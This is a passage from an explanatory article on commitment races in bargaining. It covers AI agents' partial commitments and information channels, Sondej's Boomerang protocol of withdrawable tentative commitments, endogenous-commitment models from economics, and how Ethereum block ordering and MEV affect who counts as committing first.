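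The post's author soon became less confident. On 13 April, a day after the post appeared, the author added that an agent might accidentally imagine its rival accurately while deciding what to commit to, but still gave the solution a 75% chance of working. By 16 April the author had found a more serious flaw. Suppose that Garnet has committed to punishing excessive demands. It could exempt rivals that committed to such demands before they had any idea that Garnet would exempt them. Garnet would then avoid a damaging fight with these rivals, and the exemption couldn't encourage others to commit to excessive demands, because it excludes any rival that already knows about it.

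But if agents like Garnet reason this way, an agent that commits blindly to an extreme demand will get what it wants, provided it doesn't know why the tactic works. Ignorance is again an advantage, and the race may return. The author still thought the pie rule might be useful, for the more modest reason that it could keep a small overlap from becoming a disaster.

### A more general model of AI bargaining

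DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 21 June 2026) lets agents commit bit by bit, whereas much of the argument so far treats a commitment as a single step. Its two agents will eventually bargain through programs, which are procedures that can take the other side's procedure into account, but the model is mostly about what they do beforehand. Until both know which program the other has settled on, an agent can at any time commit to some constraint on its own program, open or close a channel through which it learns of the other's commitments, or prepare by thinking and developing new abilities.

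A partial commitment rules out some programs and leaves the rest of the decision for later. Garnet might bind itself never to accept fewer than 40 of the 100 units and decide everything else once it knows more. If Hazel has done the same, they still have 20 units to bargain over, and learning of each other's commitments late has done no harm. Such commitments clash only when the two minimums add up to more than 100. Partial commitments can also be indirect. An AI could hand over its remaining decisions to a successor trained to follow a particular decision theory, or its developers could write norms of impartial bargaining into a document that outsiders can audit.

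An agent that commits also has to make its commitment verifiable and get the proof to the other side. DiGiovanni allows for this to take time, which delays the news, but he doesn't work out the effects of the delay. His model is qualitative, so it includes no estimate of how often two agents would clash. He also assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that neither agent has private information, and he leaves out reputation and the choices of human developers.

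Closing a channel is the strangest of the three actions, because the agent chooses to receive news late or not at all. Suppose Garnet wants to follow a sophisticated program but can't yet commit to it credibly. In the meantime, Hazel might commit to a very high demand. Hazel would want to do this only if it expected that to influence Garnet, so Garnet closes its channel until it is ready to commit, to show that it can't be influenced. DiGiovanni notes that this is risky, because Hazel might do the same.

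A commenter on *The Commitment Races problem* proposed a version of this for Chicken. If Alice puts on a blindfold, Bob gains nothing by throwing out his steering wheel, since she won't see it. If both wear blindfolds, neither has a reason to throw out the wheel, so they play the ordinary game without commitments. With Alice and Bob's payoffs, choosing at random in that game is worse on average than racing with a short delay, because both drivers so often Swerve.

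Kokotajlo answered that a crash could still happen if each driver expected the other to go without a blindfold. Alice's blindfold can also deter Bob only if he sees it before he commits. If he has already thrown out his steering wheel, the blindfold just keeps her from finding out. Blocking a channel of information is itself a commitment, and news of it can also arrive late.

### When looking makes the deal worse

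Watching the other car could only help the two drivers, because Alice's choice to throw out her wheel didn't depend on whether Bob was looking. DiGiovanni's *Taboo “equilibrium”*, a later post in the same series, explains why this may not be true of AIs. Suppose that Garnet has registered its program on a trusted server where Hazel can read it. Reading it would let Hazel choose a compatible demand and avoid conflict. But Garnet can anticipate that an agent that looks is probably planning to adapt, so Garnet has a reason to write a program that demands more if Hazel has looked. If the program can't include such a condition, Garnet could watch the server and lock in a high demand as soon as Hazel reads the program.

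Suppose Hazel would get 30 units if it looked at the other agent's demand before committing. If it committed without looking, it would get 50 units if the two demands were compatible and nothing if they clashed. Hazel does better not to look if it thinks the chance of compatible demands is above 60%. It would then accept up to a 40% risk of conflict that looking would have avoided. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, had made the underlying point that an agent loses the chance to influence the other's demand if it waits until it knows what that demand is.

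Bob clashes with Alice because he can't learn in time that she has committed, so faster news could help. Hazel may clash with Garnet even when the information is available immediately, because Hazel has a reason not to read it. A faster channel would not help in that case unless Garnet could also bind itself not to punish Hazel for using it.

DiGiovanni also considers whether two AIs that reason in the same way might avoid conflict by each taking its own choice as evidence of the other's. He doubts that this would be reliable, because even AIs that shared a decision theory might model the situation differently or notice different evidence. He claims only that none of these routes guarantees compatible demands, not that conflict is inevitable or that risking it is always rational.

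From this he concludes that researchers shouldn't assume AIs will reach a Nash equilibrium. That would require each AI to predict the other's plan correctly, and they may have a reason to avoid learning it. Past behaviour might help, but an AI's record in small disputes may be a poor guide to what it will do when the stakes are high. He suggests that researchers instead consider what each agent might plausibly believe and what it would do as a result.

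The calculations for the two drivers assume an equilibrium, and outcomes can be much worse without one. Suppose that λd is 0.5, far above the limit of 0.159, but each driver believes the other gets openings only a tenth as often. Each then thinks that committing is worth −0.5 and throws out the wheel at the first opening. In fact committing is worth −59.5, and 39% of races end in a crash. Drivers who commit at every opening in equilibrium never accept so high a risk, but these drivers do because they underestimate it.

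### Tests on language models

No published experiment seems to have tested whether AI agents behave like this when news of a commitment arrives late. Researchers have tested language models in many games where the players' interests conflict. In a benchmark built on game theory, agents based on 15 frontier models chose the socially beneficial action in only 62% of cases, and changing the games to encourage better choices improved outcomes by up to 18%. Such results show that models can't be relied on to find the cooperative outcome, but not whether a model would hurry to bind itself or how much a delay would matter.

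An experiment to test whether slow news causes incompatible demands would be fairly cheap to run. Two models could divide a sum of money, each with a tool that permanently fixes its own demand, and the software could notify each model of the other's commitment after a set number of steps. If slow news causes clashes, they should become less common as the delay falls to zero. A second version could let each model choose whether to open the notice, and tell the other model if it did. If the models then committed without opening their notices, the clashes would continue even with no delay, as DiGiovanni's argument implies.

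## The Boomerang protocol: a period in which commitments can be withdrawn

Alice and Bob crash because neither can put the wheel back once the news arrives. The Boomerang protocol would let them put it back. Filip Sondej proposed the protocol in *Boomerang*, posted on 30 May 2023 according to LessWrong's index *Commitment Mechanisms*. In his version of Chicken, a wheel thrown out of the window comes back a minute later, and the driver can catch it or let it go for good.

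The protocol runs on a commitment infrastructure, a shared system that records, orders and enforces commitments. Sondej calls this system M and suggests it could be a blockchain network such as Ethereum or a powerful international body. Everyone must accept M's record of when each party published its commitment, and committing through M must be easier, cheaper or more credible than committing another way.

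### The rules

Every commitment begins with a tentative period of fixed length T and becomes binding only when that period ends, at its freeze time. Nobody can shorten the period. If Alice could end hers early, Bob could do the same, and they would race to end their periods instead.

During the tentative period, each party decides whether to keep the commitment or withdraw it, and sends M a hash of the decision. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a message. Anyone who has the message can compute the hash, but in practice nobody can recover the message from the hash. After the freeze time, the party reveals the decision, and M checks that it produces the same hash. If it doesn't, M rejects the commitment.

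If Bob hashed only his decision, Alice could hash each of his few options and see which one matched. Bob therefore adds a salt, a long random number, to his decision before he hashes it. With a salt of 128 binary digits, Alice would have to try up to about 3.4 × 10³⁸ numbers for each possible decision.

Bob might also want to show Alice his decision early, to frighten her into withdrawing. To prevent this, the protocol lets anyone who knows a decision before its freeze time cancel the commitment. M could do this by accepting a cancellation from anyone who submits the correct decision and salt. Bob then can't prove to Alice that he is going to keep his commitment without giving her the salt, which she can use to cancel it.

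The last basic rule lets a party make its decision depend on another party's, but only if the other party's commitment freezes earlier. Since T is the same for everyone, commitments freeze in the order they were published, so a party can respond only to commitments published before its own.

### Alice, Bob and the returning wheel

Sondej gives Alice and Bob a tentative period of one minute and three minutes until their cars meet.

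| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0:01 | Alice publishes a commitment to Dare. It will freeze at 1:01. |
| 0:02 | Bob hasn't noticed and also publishes a commitment to Dare. It will freeze at 1:02. |
| 0:53 | Bob sends the hash of "If Alice doesn't withdraw, I withdraw". |
| 0:55 | Alice sends the hash of "I don't withdraw". |
| 1:04 | Bob reveals his decision. |
| 1:07 | Alice reveals hers. M makes her commitment binding and withdraws Bob's. |

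Bob now has nearly two minutes to Swerve, and he does. He gets −20 and Alice gets 10, just as if he had seen her wheel go out of the window in time. Bob sent his hash first, but this makes no difference because neither could read the other's.

### Why Bob gives way and Alice doesn't

The table shows the payoffs for each decision Bob could make, with Alice's payoff first.

| Bob's hidden decision | Alice keeps her commitment | Alice withdraws |
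|---|---|---|
| Keep, whatever Alice does | −100, −100 | −20, 10 |
| Withdraw, whatever Alice does | 10, −20 | Both are free to choose again |
| Withdraw unless Alice withdraws | 10, −20 | −20, 10 |

Alice will have made her decision before she learns Bob's, so he can't change it and can compare his options one column at a time. If Alice keeps her commitment, the conditional decision gets him 80 more than keeping his own. If she withdraws, it gets him 10, the best payoff in the game. No unconditional decision would do better in either case.

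This argument depends on the secrecy. If Bob could prove to Alice at 0:53 that he would keep his commitment whatever happened, she would withdraw to avoid a crash, and he would get 10 instead of −20. Alice would want to prove the same thing to him, and the first to do so would win.

If Alice expects Bob to choose the conditional decision, she keeps her commitment, because she gets 10 by keeping it and −20 by withdrawing it. If there is a probability r that Bob keeps his commitment whatever she does, keeping hers is worth 10 − 110r, which is better than −20 as long as r is below 3/11, or about 27.3%. Bob has no reason to be stubborn if this is the only game they will ever play. Sondej also expects the rules to create a convention in which whoever publishes first gets to Dare, and thinks that departing from it would only hurt the person who did so.

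But the rules as he states them have a gap. Suppose Bob keeps his commitment unconditionally and reveals this at 1:04, when Alice has sent the hash of her decision to keep hers but hasn't revealed it. If she sends M the wrong salt, M rejects her commitment, and she can still Swerve and get −20 instead of −100. Her decision at 0:55 was not quite final, so Bob may still be able to frighten her into Swerving.

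M could close the gap by making Bob wait until Alice has revealed her decision, but waiting causes problems when many parties use the system. Sondej ran into this problem with an alternative to hashing, in which M issues a random number at the freeze time and the party must quote it in its final decision. Bob might quote his number quickly and choose to Dare, hoping that Alice would hear of it before she decided, so M would have to hold back Bob's number until Alice had finished. If anyone's commitment might conflict with anyone else's, M would have to hold back nearly every commitment in the system.

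A timed commitment might work better. This cryptographic tool hides a message until a set date, after which anyone can open it, even if the sender refuses. Alice would then be unable to withhold her decision after seeing Bob's.

### How long the tentative period must be

The tentative period has to be longer than the news delay plus the time a party needs to decide. Suppose news takes d seconds and a driver needs s seconds to think and send a hash. If Bob publishes just after Alice, he hears about her commitment about d seconds later and has to send his decision within T seconds of publishing. He can manage this only if

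T > d + s.

If he publishes later than that, he has more time to spare, because news of her commitment is already on its way. Alice doesn't need a longer period either, because once d seconds have passed without news of an earlier commitment, she knows that hers came first. If news takes one second and a decision takes ten, any period over 11 seconds works, so a minute is more than enough.

Unpredictable delays are harder to allow for. Suppose the delay is exponentially distributed with an average of 20 seconds. It then has no upper limit, and however long Bob has already waited, he can expect to wait another 20 seconds on average. If T is one minute and he needs ten seconds to decide, the news has to arrive within 50 seconds of his own commitment. It will be too late 8.2% of the time (e^(−50/20)). Bob then keeps his commitment because he believes he is first, and they crash. If T is two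 minutes, this happens only 0.4% of the time.

But the period can't be longer than the situation allows. If the cars were going to meet after 50 seconds, no commitment would freeze before the crash, and the drivers would be playing ordinary Chicken. In other disputes, deciding could take longer than getting the news. A government may hear of a rival's commitment within minutes and then need months to work out whether it conflicts with its own commitment.

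That is one reason to have a tentative period. Sondej notes that in a game as simple as Chicken, Bob could get much the same protection by committing to "If I came second, I Swerve". But to define coming second, he has to know in advance what others might commit to. With a tentative period, he can wait until he sees their actual commitments and then check whether they conflict with his. Sondej wanted to deal with hasty thinking as well as slow news, since parties that race to commit may later regret what they chose.

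A tentative period would not help with Kokotajlo's most worrying cases, in which AIs bind themselves before they have heard of each other. Garnet committed five years before meeting Hazel, so it could withdraw its commitment in response only if the period lasted more than five years. Two AIs that don't know about each other are also unlikely to have registered their commitments in the same system.

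### The race to publish first

Boomerang makes it much safer to commit without knowing what the other party has done. Bob risks a crash if he throws out a real wheel, but if he publishes a tentative commitment, the worst he should expect is to find that Alice committed first and get −20, the same as if he had let her win.

The table applies this to the earlier model of random openings. It shows what committing is worth on average to a driver who has heard nothing and gets an opening after the first d seconds. The last column assumes that the tentative period is long enough and that both drivers follow the protocol.

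| λd | Throwing out a real wheel | Publishing a tentative commitment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.5 | 8.5 |
| 0.10 | −9.9 | 7.1 |
| 0.20 | −26.3 | 4.6 |
| 0.50 | −59.5 | −1.8 |

A driver who holds back gets −20 in every row. With real wheels, the drivers no longer commit at every opening once λd exceeds about 0.159. With Boomerang, both publish as soon as they can, however slow the news is. One gets 10 and the other gets −20, for an average of −5, the same as in a race with instant news.

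So there is still a race, as Sondej says. He wants a single race at the very beginning, after which speed no longer matters. But being fast in that race is worth more than before. If Alice doubles her rate of openings by practising and Bob doesn't, she publishes first two thirds of the time and averages 0, while he averages −10. Practising gains her 5 points, whether or not Bob has practised too. With real wheels and λd starting at 0.05, it gained her 3.5 points if Bob hadn't practised and 2.1 if he had, because her extra speed also caused more crashes.

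When both drivers practise, it no longer makes them crash more often, but they are back at −5 each and have wasted the effort. Boomerang is also not always better than having no way to commit. In the version of Chicken where both drivers get 0 if they both Swerve, they averaged −2.2 without commitments.

### A fourth rule, for striking a better deal

Under these rules, Alice still drives straight and Bob still swerves. There may be another outcome that both would prefer, but to reach it Alice would have to give up her winning position first. Bob could then do whatever he liked, because her decision can't depend on a commitment that freezes after hers.

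Sondej therefore adds a rule that lets a party invite an earlier committer to make its decision depend on a later commitment. The earlier committer can refuse, and may want to. Alice wins because she can't respond to Bob, and she would lose that advantage if he could force her to take his later commitments into account.

In the example, Bob thinks of a deal at 0:37. Both cars would stop, and he would publicly declare Alice the tougher driver and pay her one point. She would get 11 instead of 10, and he would get −1 instead of −20. He publishes a tentative commitment to do this if she withdraws her commitment to Dare, and invites her to make her decision depend on his. At 0:55, she sends the hash of a decision to withdraw if Bob goes through with his offer. Bob sends his decision to follow through at 1:31, his new commitment freezes at 1:37, and he reveals the decision at 1:39. M then binds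 him to the deal and releases Alice from her commitment.

Alice can trust this arrangement because she gives up nothing unless Bob is bound. If he withdraws the offer, her commitment to Dare stands and his payoff returns to −20.

One detail of the example needs correcting. At 0:53, Bob repeats his earlier decision to withdraw his original commitment if Alice doesn't withdraw hers. But under the deal she does withdraw hers, so his decision, read literally, leaves him bound both to Dare and to stop. He could avoid this by withdrawing the original commitment unconditionally. The mistake shows how easily parties could bind themselves to something they didn't intend when several conditional commitments refer to one another.

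The deal creates 20 points of extra value, and Bob offers Alice only one of them. She can refuse and wait for a better offer, since he would still gain by giving her any share below 20 points. This turns the tentative period into a negotiation. If she refuses an offer at 0:59, Bob may not have time to make another, and they would then lose all 20 points. Sondej suggests forbidding new offers shortly before Alice's freeze time and making her wait a little before she refuses one, which would make it clear when an offer was the last. In theory, though, this lets Bob make the final offer, and he only has to offer her slightly more than the 10 points she already has.

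Commitments might also depend on one another in a circle. As a simple safeguard, Sondej proposes that a party which lets an earlier commitment depend on its own should give up the right to depend on anything published between the two. He isn't sure this would be enough in more complicated cases. A bolder option is to allow circles and have M pick an outcome that can't be improved for one party without hurting another. If there are several such outcomes, earlier committers get priority.

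### Is it still a commitment?

A commenter on the post objected that Boomerang doesn't describe commitments. The commenter argued that a commitment has power because the other side knows that nothing can change it, and that one its maker can take back is "a meaningless statement of intent". Sondej replied that he used "commitment" to mean the final, locked version.

That answers the objection, because Alice's tentative commitment doesn't have to frighten anyone. Its purpose is to set the order in which their decisions freeze. Although Bob has no proof at 0:30 that she will Dare, he does have proof that her decision will freeze before his and that he will be the one who can respond. That proof is enough to make him choose the conditional decision, which in turn makes it worthwhile for her to keep her commitment.

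The same commenter thought Alice would be better off with a real commitment than with one Bob could talk her out of. Another reader answered that Bob can ask her to withdraw but can't make her do it. Alice knows he will still be able to back down after her commitment has frozen, so she would practically always keep it. The reader allowed for a few exceptions, such as when Bob is verifiably updateless and Alice is not. If his policy is to Dare whatever happens, she has good reason to withdraw.

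### Throwing out a real wheel

The part of the objection about committing outside the system is harder to answer. Suppose Bob uses Boomerang and Alice throws out a real steering wheel. Even if Bob published his commitment first, he will see that her wheel is gone while he can still withdraw, and he will withdraw. Alice can beat his earlier commitment with a later one because hers binds at once.

The table compares the two methods when openings come every ten seconds on average, news takes one second to arrive, and the tentative period lasts one minute. It gives average payoffs, with Alice's first.

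| | Bob uses Boomerang | Bob throws out a real wheel |
|---|---|---|
| Alice uses Boomerang | −5, −5 | −20, 10 |
| Alice throws out a real wheel | 10, −20 | −14.0, −14.0 |

Alice and Bob each do better committing with a real wheel, whatever the other does. This is another prisoner's dilemma, and it leads back to the original race. Both drivers would stay in the system only if committing outside it carried an extra penalty of at least 15 points.

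Sondej regards this as the hardest part of his proposal. He conceded to the commenter that it may be too easy to commit in other ways, and that creating a dominant system would take "a crazy amount of cooperation". He hopes people would use M because everyone else did. Its users could also agree to punish anyone who committed by other means. But punishing people burdens whoever does it, so each user would prefer to leave it to the others. The offence also has to be easy to recognise. A smart contract (a program that runs on a blockchain) either exists or doesn't, but it may be hard to say whether a politician has staked her reputation on something.

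The commenter listed some ways people already commit themselves, such as public announcements, contracts with third parties and not bringing enough money to pay. A buyer who leaves his wallet at home needs no infrastructure to commit himself, and it's hard to see how M could stop him.

Sondej suggests starting with a few of the most important players and letting others join gradually. He also thinks it may be better to start early. A party that has already gained an advantage in making ruthless commitments will oppose the protocol, while parties that don't yet know who will be strongest have more reason to accept it.

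### Ruthless reputations and hired proxies

Bob loses 80 points if he refuses to withdraw when Alice published first. He has no reason to do this in a single game, but he may have one if he will play again. If his refusal makes later opponents withdraw even when they published before him, he gains 30 points each time and comes out ahead after three such games. He has to survive the first game to benefit, so this could work for a firm in a price war but not for a driver who dies in the crash.

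Sondej considers making everyone anonymous, which would stop people from building such reputations but would also destroy good ones, including a record of keeping one's word. Alternatively, the system could erase the identity of anyone who behaved ruthlessly. But then a new identity would be evidence that its owner had been ruthless, and Bob would regain his reputation for ruthlessness.

A proxy could defeat the secrecy rule. Bob announces that he will keep his commitment whatever happens, then pays someone to choose the salt and send the hash in his name. The proxy tells no one the salt, not even Bob, so Alice can't cancel his commitment. If the proxy is known to carry out clients' stated decisions, she has good reason to believe the announcement well before her own freeze time. Alice could hire a proxy too, and they would then race to hire one first.

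Sondej asks how to make such proxies impractical but doesn't answer. His cancellation rule offers some protection, because the proxy knows Bob's decision and could cancel Bob's commitment. Alice would gain 30 points if it did, so she could offer the proxy a large bribe. Schelling saw the same weakness in the house buyer's bet. Bob would need a proxy that valued its future business more than any bribe Alice could pay.

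Even the timing of a hash can reveal information. If Alice sends hers a second after publishing, she probably hasn't spent that second considering whether to withdraw. This is weak evidence that she will keep her commitment, so both drivers might rush to send their hashes. To prevent this, M could accept hashes only after part of the tentative period has passed. In the example, it could accept them only in the last 15 seconds before each freeze time, and neither driver would have to change anything.

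### Plans that become more expensive to change

Boomerang lets people withdraw free of charge until a set time, and not at all after that. *A Theory of Endogenous Commitment* (Caruana and Einav, 2008) studies a more gradual arrangement. Two players announce what they plan to do on a fixed future date. They can change their plans as often as they like, but the cost of each change rises from zero at the start to a prohibitive amount just before the deadline. The players' payoffs depend only on their final plans and the money they spent on changes.

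Their first example is a market with one established firm and one possible entrant. The table gives the established firm's payoff first.

| | Entrant enters | Entrant stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Established firm fights | 2, −10 | 10, 0 |
| Established firm doesn't fight | 5, 3 | 12, 0 |

If the established firm could bind itself first, it would commit to fight, the entrant would stay out, and the payoffs would be 10 and 0. If the entrant could bind itself first, it would enter, the established firm wouldn't fight, and the payoffs would be 5 and 3.

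Both can now revise their plans between time 0 and time 20, and a change at time t costs t. We can solve this by working backward from the end. After time 10, nobody changes plans, because no change could gain more than 10. Until then, an entrant that faces a fight will leave, since this saves it 10. Just before time 5, the established firm would pay slightly less than 5 to start fighting, because the entrant would then leave and the established firm's payoff would rise from 5 to 10. The entrant foresees this and stays out from the beginning. The established firm never has to fight, and the payoffs are 12 and 0, which neither order of binding moves would produce.

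Their main result is that, with two players, the outcome doesn't depend on who moves first or exactly when, as long as both can revise their plans often enough. They prove this for games in which each player has two actions, and report that it extends to larger games. The exceptions are special cases, such as a perfectly symmetric game. In the two-action games, at most one player changes plans in equilibrium, and only once. With three or more players, the order of moves can matter.

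Suppose Alice would lose 110 in a crash and Bob would lose 100. In Boomerang, the order of commitments decides the outcome, so Alice would win if she published a second before Bob. Now suppose that both instead face the same rising penalty for changing plans. If both plan to Dare, Alice gains 90 by giving way and Bob gains 80. When the penalty is between 80 and 90, Bob will no longer give way but Alice still will. She can foresee this, so she plans to Swerve from the start, however quick she is.

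A gradually rising penalty for withdrawing therefore removes the reward for speed, but it favors whichever side a crash would hurt least. It can also be wasteful. In some versions of the market example, the established firm first plans to fight, waits until it has become too expensive for the entrant to come in, and then pays to call off the fight.

Caruana and Einav assume that each player sees the other's announcements immediately, so they don't show how late news would affect the arrangement. It would probably do little harm near the start, when a driver who discovers a clash can change plans with little loss. A delay around the time Bob becomes locked in could do more harm.

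Caruana and Einav mention a real case that resembles a withdrawn tentative commitment. Boeing and Airbus both put resources into developing a very large passenger aircraft, but Boeing eventually backed out and Airbus launched the A380. Following an earlier study by Esty and Ghemawat, Caruana and Einav explain this by what each firm stood to lose. Boeing already sold the closest substitute, the 747, so it would have suffered more than Airbus from fierce competition in that part of the market.

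### Firms that can go back on their timing

Economists have also modelled firms that announce when they will move and can then pay to change their minds. Suppose two restaurant chains plan to open in the same shopping mall. Each wants to see the other's prices before setting its own, so both want to open second. If both wait, each does worse than if either had gone first. This is a coordination problem like Chicken, except that the advantage goes to the firm that waits while the other moves.

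Each chain announces whether it will lead or follow. After hearing the other's announcement, it can switch roles by paying a fine, perhaps to the mall's owner. Suppose both announce that they will follow, and switching to lead would gain the high-cost chain 3 and the low-cost chain 5, before the fine. With a fine of 4, only the low-cost chain will switch. It can see that it will end up leading anyway, so it announces from the start that it will lead and avoids the fine.

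A fine of 2 would deter neither chain and a fine of 6 would deter both. The problem returns in both cases, because either chain could again be the one to follow. The fine solves the problem only if it deters one chain but not the other, so whoever sets it needs to know a good deal about both.

Boomerang works without this information because it separates the parties by their place in the queue. Adding a fine for withdrawals would do little to slow the race to publish. At λd = 0.1, a driver who has heard nothing is 90.5% sure of being first. Even with a fine of 80 points, publishing would be worth −0.5 on average, still far better than −20. With a larger fine, Bob would rather crash than withdraw.

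### Untested so far

Nobody appears to have built or tested Boomerang. Sondej presents it as a proposal, invites readers to find ways of breaking it, and lists adoption, reputations and proxies as remaining work. Programmers have long used hashes to hide a message and reveal it later, so that part of the protocol should be straightforward. The argument that people would behave as the protocol intends rests on a table of payoffs.

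The experiments with student firms give some reason for doubt, because many followers refused to give way to a commitment they had seen in time. Bob has a much stronger reason to back down than those students, who lost little by refusing. But in disputes where a party loses little by refusing, parties that publish second may often keep their commitments out of resentment, and parties that publish first would then have to worry about that possibility.

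Alice and Bob also publish only one second apart, and everything that follows depends on M recording that Alice was first. If the two messages reach different parts of the system in different orders, M needs a way to determine which counts as earlier.

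## Public ledgers as a record of who committed first

Sondej suggested that Ethereum could keep this record. Ethereum is a blockchain, a database that many computers share and that stores messages in ordered blocks. It also runs programs called smart contracts, so Alice and Bob could use it both to bind themselves and to prove who did so first.

### How a contract binds its author

Anyone can publish a smart contract for a fee, and anyone can read it. The contract can hold money, and its author can't change how it runs after publishing it. Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, call a commitment absolute if its maker can't revoke it and it can depend on what others have committed to. A smart contract can meet both conditions.

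A public ledger could also fix a weakness in the bet made by Schelling's house buyer, which the seller could defeat by paying the other bettor to cancel it. The buyer could instead lock his $5,000 in a contract that nobody could cancel and that would destroy the money if he paid more than $16,000 for the house.

The contract needs a record of what the buyer paid. It can read this from the blockchain if the sale takes place there, but if the buyer pays cash, it needs an oracle, a person or service that reports outside facts to it. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) singles out investment as a good use for contracts because they can hold the deposits and make the transfers themselves.

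An unreliable oracle raises the fine needed for commitment. With a reliable oracle, Alice needed a fine of more than 80 points to commit her to Dare. If the oracle is wrong one time in ten, she pays the fine 90% of the time when she Swerves and 10% of the time when she Dares, so the fine has to exceed 100 points. Even then, the contract can only take her money, not stop her from turning the wheel.

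### How the network agrees on an order

Some computers receive Alice's message before Bob's and others receive Bob's first, so the network needs a rule for choosing one order. According to *Proof-of-stake (PoS)*, a page on Ethereum's website, the network divides time into 12-second slots. In each slot, it randomly picks one validator, a participant who has put down a deposit, to propose a block of transactions. The other computers check that the block is valid by running its transactions in the listed order, and a committee of validators then votes on it.

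This order can still change for a while. Slow connections may leave validators with different views of the latest block, and they then follow the branch with the most votes. A block becomes final once validators with at least two thirds of all deposits have backed it. *EIP-8198* (Beekhuizen, Monnot and Busa, 2026), a draft proposal for changing Ethereum, gives the time this takes as about 13 minutes, while *Single slot finality*, another page on Ethereum's website, gives about 15. Reversing a final block would cost an attacker at least a third of all deposits.

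A shared order can prevent clashes, but only if the commitments depend on it. Suppose Alice and Bob both use a contract that accepts the first commitment to Dare and rejects any later one. Even if they send their messages at the same instant, the contract binds only one of them, and the other has until the cars meet to find out and Swerve. If they instead publish two separate contracts, neither of which checks for the other, both are bound and they crash, even though the ledger proves who was first.

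### Paying to be first

On Ethereum, the first message is the one placed earlier in the chain, which may not be the one sent first. If Alice and Bob send their messages one second apart at a random moment, there is an 11 in 12 chance that both fall in the same slot. If both go into the same block, the block's builder decides which comes first.

Users can add a tip to encourage a proposer to include their transaction. Most proposers have specialists build their blocks. CVJ.CH's *Ethereum Glamsterdam Upgrade* (2026) reports that over 88% of Ethereum blocks come through MEV-Boost, software that connects proposers with outside builders. MEV stands for maximal extractable value, the most that someone can earn by including, leaving out and reordering transactions, on top of the normal fees and rewards. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023)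 describes one way to earn it, called frontrunning. A block producer sees a pending transaction, simulates its effects, and inserts its own transaction just before the pending one.

With the contract that accepts only one Dare, going first is worth 30 points to each driver, the difference between 10 and −20. If they can keep outbidding each other for the earlier place, the winning bid will approach 30. The winner then drives straight on and gets 10, but pays the builder about 30, so both drivers end up with about −20. Nobody crashes, but the drivers do worse than in a race with real wheels at λd = 0.1, where they averaged −14.0.

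Alice could avoid the bidding by sending her message privately to a builder, as some users already do. Bob then can't see the message and outbid her, but he also doesn't learn of her commitment until the block is published. If their contracts ignore each other, her secrecy makes a clash more likely.

A proposer can also delay a message, even when there are several proposers at once. *MEV in Multiple Concurrent Proposer Blockchains* (2025) models a proposer who can earn MEV by delaying a transaction, but whose expected tip shrinks exponentially with the delay. Suppose the expected tip halves every second and Bob offers the proposer 5 points to delay Alice's message by one second. Alice then has to tip more than 10 points to make immediate inclusion more profitable.

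### Proposers who wait

The cut-off between one block and the next is also uncertain. A proposer is supposed to publish its block at the start of the slot, but other validators will vote for any valid block that reaches them within four seconds. Rasheed, Desai and Gujar (2026) explain in *Let Leaders Play Games* that a proposer with a fast connection can use this time to collect more transactions and MEV. In practice, the most profitable delay is between 2.5 and 3 seconds.

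Suppose Alice sends her message half a second before a slot starts and Bob sends his two seconds after it starts. If the proposer builds the block on time, it can include her message, but his has to wait for the next block. If the proposer waits 2.5 seconds, the block can include both, and Bob can pay to be placed ahead of her.

The proposer risks losing the block if too few validators receive it in time. In the paper's description of Ethereum, a block needs 85 votes out of 127. If each validator has a 75% chance of getting the block before the deadline, it passes about 98% of the time, but at 60% it passes about 7% of the time. So a proposer can wait with little risk up to a point, after which the risk rises steeply.

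Voters have little reason to punish a proposer for the delay. They can't tell a deliberate wait from a slow connection, and they are paid only if they vote with the majority. Moving the deadline wouldn't help, because proposers would adjust to the new one.

Rasheed and colleagues propose having two proposers compete in every slot. Voters would report which block reached them first, and the proposers' rewards would depend on how quickly their blocks spread. If both are equally well connected, it is an equilibrium for neither to wait. If their connections differ, the faster one waits only when the other is so slow that it barely meets the deadline.

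*Timing Games in Responsive Consensus Protocols* (2025) finds that validators' delays in proposing blocks are often a prisoner's dilemma, since each validator gains by waiting but all of them earn block rewards more slowly when everyone waits. It proposes paying more for faster blocks, with validators voting on how timely each block was. This would make the cut-off for getting into a block more predictable, but builders would still choose the order of transactions within it.

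### Shorter slots and early promises

Beekhuizen and colleagues propose shortening Ethereum's slots from 12 seconds to 10, which would also cut the time to finality from about 13 minutes to 10.7. But two messages sent a second apart would still fall in the same slot 90% of the time, compared with 92% now. The change may also not happen soon. In November 2026, the research group Ethlabs said it would withdraw the proposal from a planned upgrade called Hegotá to focus on protecting Ethereum against quantum computers, according to The Block's *Ethlabs proposes advancing Ethereum's post-quantum to 2027, citing AI acceleration* (2026).

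Preconfirmations, which are early promises that a transaction will go into a coming block, are another way to shorten the wait. Beekhuizen and colleagues regard them as a way to cover up the 12-second delay while adding complexity and requiring more trust in others.

A preconfirmation is itself a commitment, so it has to be credible. Bob would give up as many as 30 points to get ahead of Alice, so whoever promises her the earlier place must stand to lose more than 30 by breaking the promise. A promise only to include her message wouldn't be enough, because the builder could keep that promise and still put Bob's message first.

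### Hiding a commitment until it has a place

Alice could also use a commit-and-reveal scheme to hide her message until its place is settled. She first publishes a salted hash, as in the Boomerang protocol, and reveals the message once the hash is in a block. If the rules count her place from the hash, Bob can't get ahead of her by reading the message and then paying for priority. The hash also proves that she had settled on the wording by the time that block appeared.

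But it doesn't hide that she sent something. If Dare is the only commitment worth making, Bob can guess what the hash contains and pay to have his own commitment recorded first.

The hash also doesn't prove that she will go through with the commitment. She could publish one hash for Dare and another for Swerve, then reveal whichever suits her. The rules could allow each driver only one hash and take a deposit from anyone who fails to reveal it. But the system could enforce this only if it knew which addresses belong to the same person.

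Hiding the message also delays when Bob learns what Alice has committed to, and her commitment can't deter him until then. If she has to reveal it in a later block, the added delay is at least one slot.

Ethereum's developers plan to use commit-and-reveal for the blocks themselves. In the new system, the proposer publishes a builder's commitment to the contents of a block, the builder reveals the contents, and a committee checks whether the reveal was on time (Frances, 2026, in *Ethereum News*). This reduces the need for trusted go-betweens, but builders can still choose the order of transactions. The system is part of the Glamsterdam upgrade, which had no launch date for the main network in late November 2026, according to The Block's *Ethereum devs schedule Glamsterdam upgrade for Hoodi testnet on Dec. 15* (2026).

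### Who deploys first

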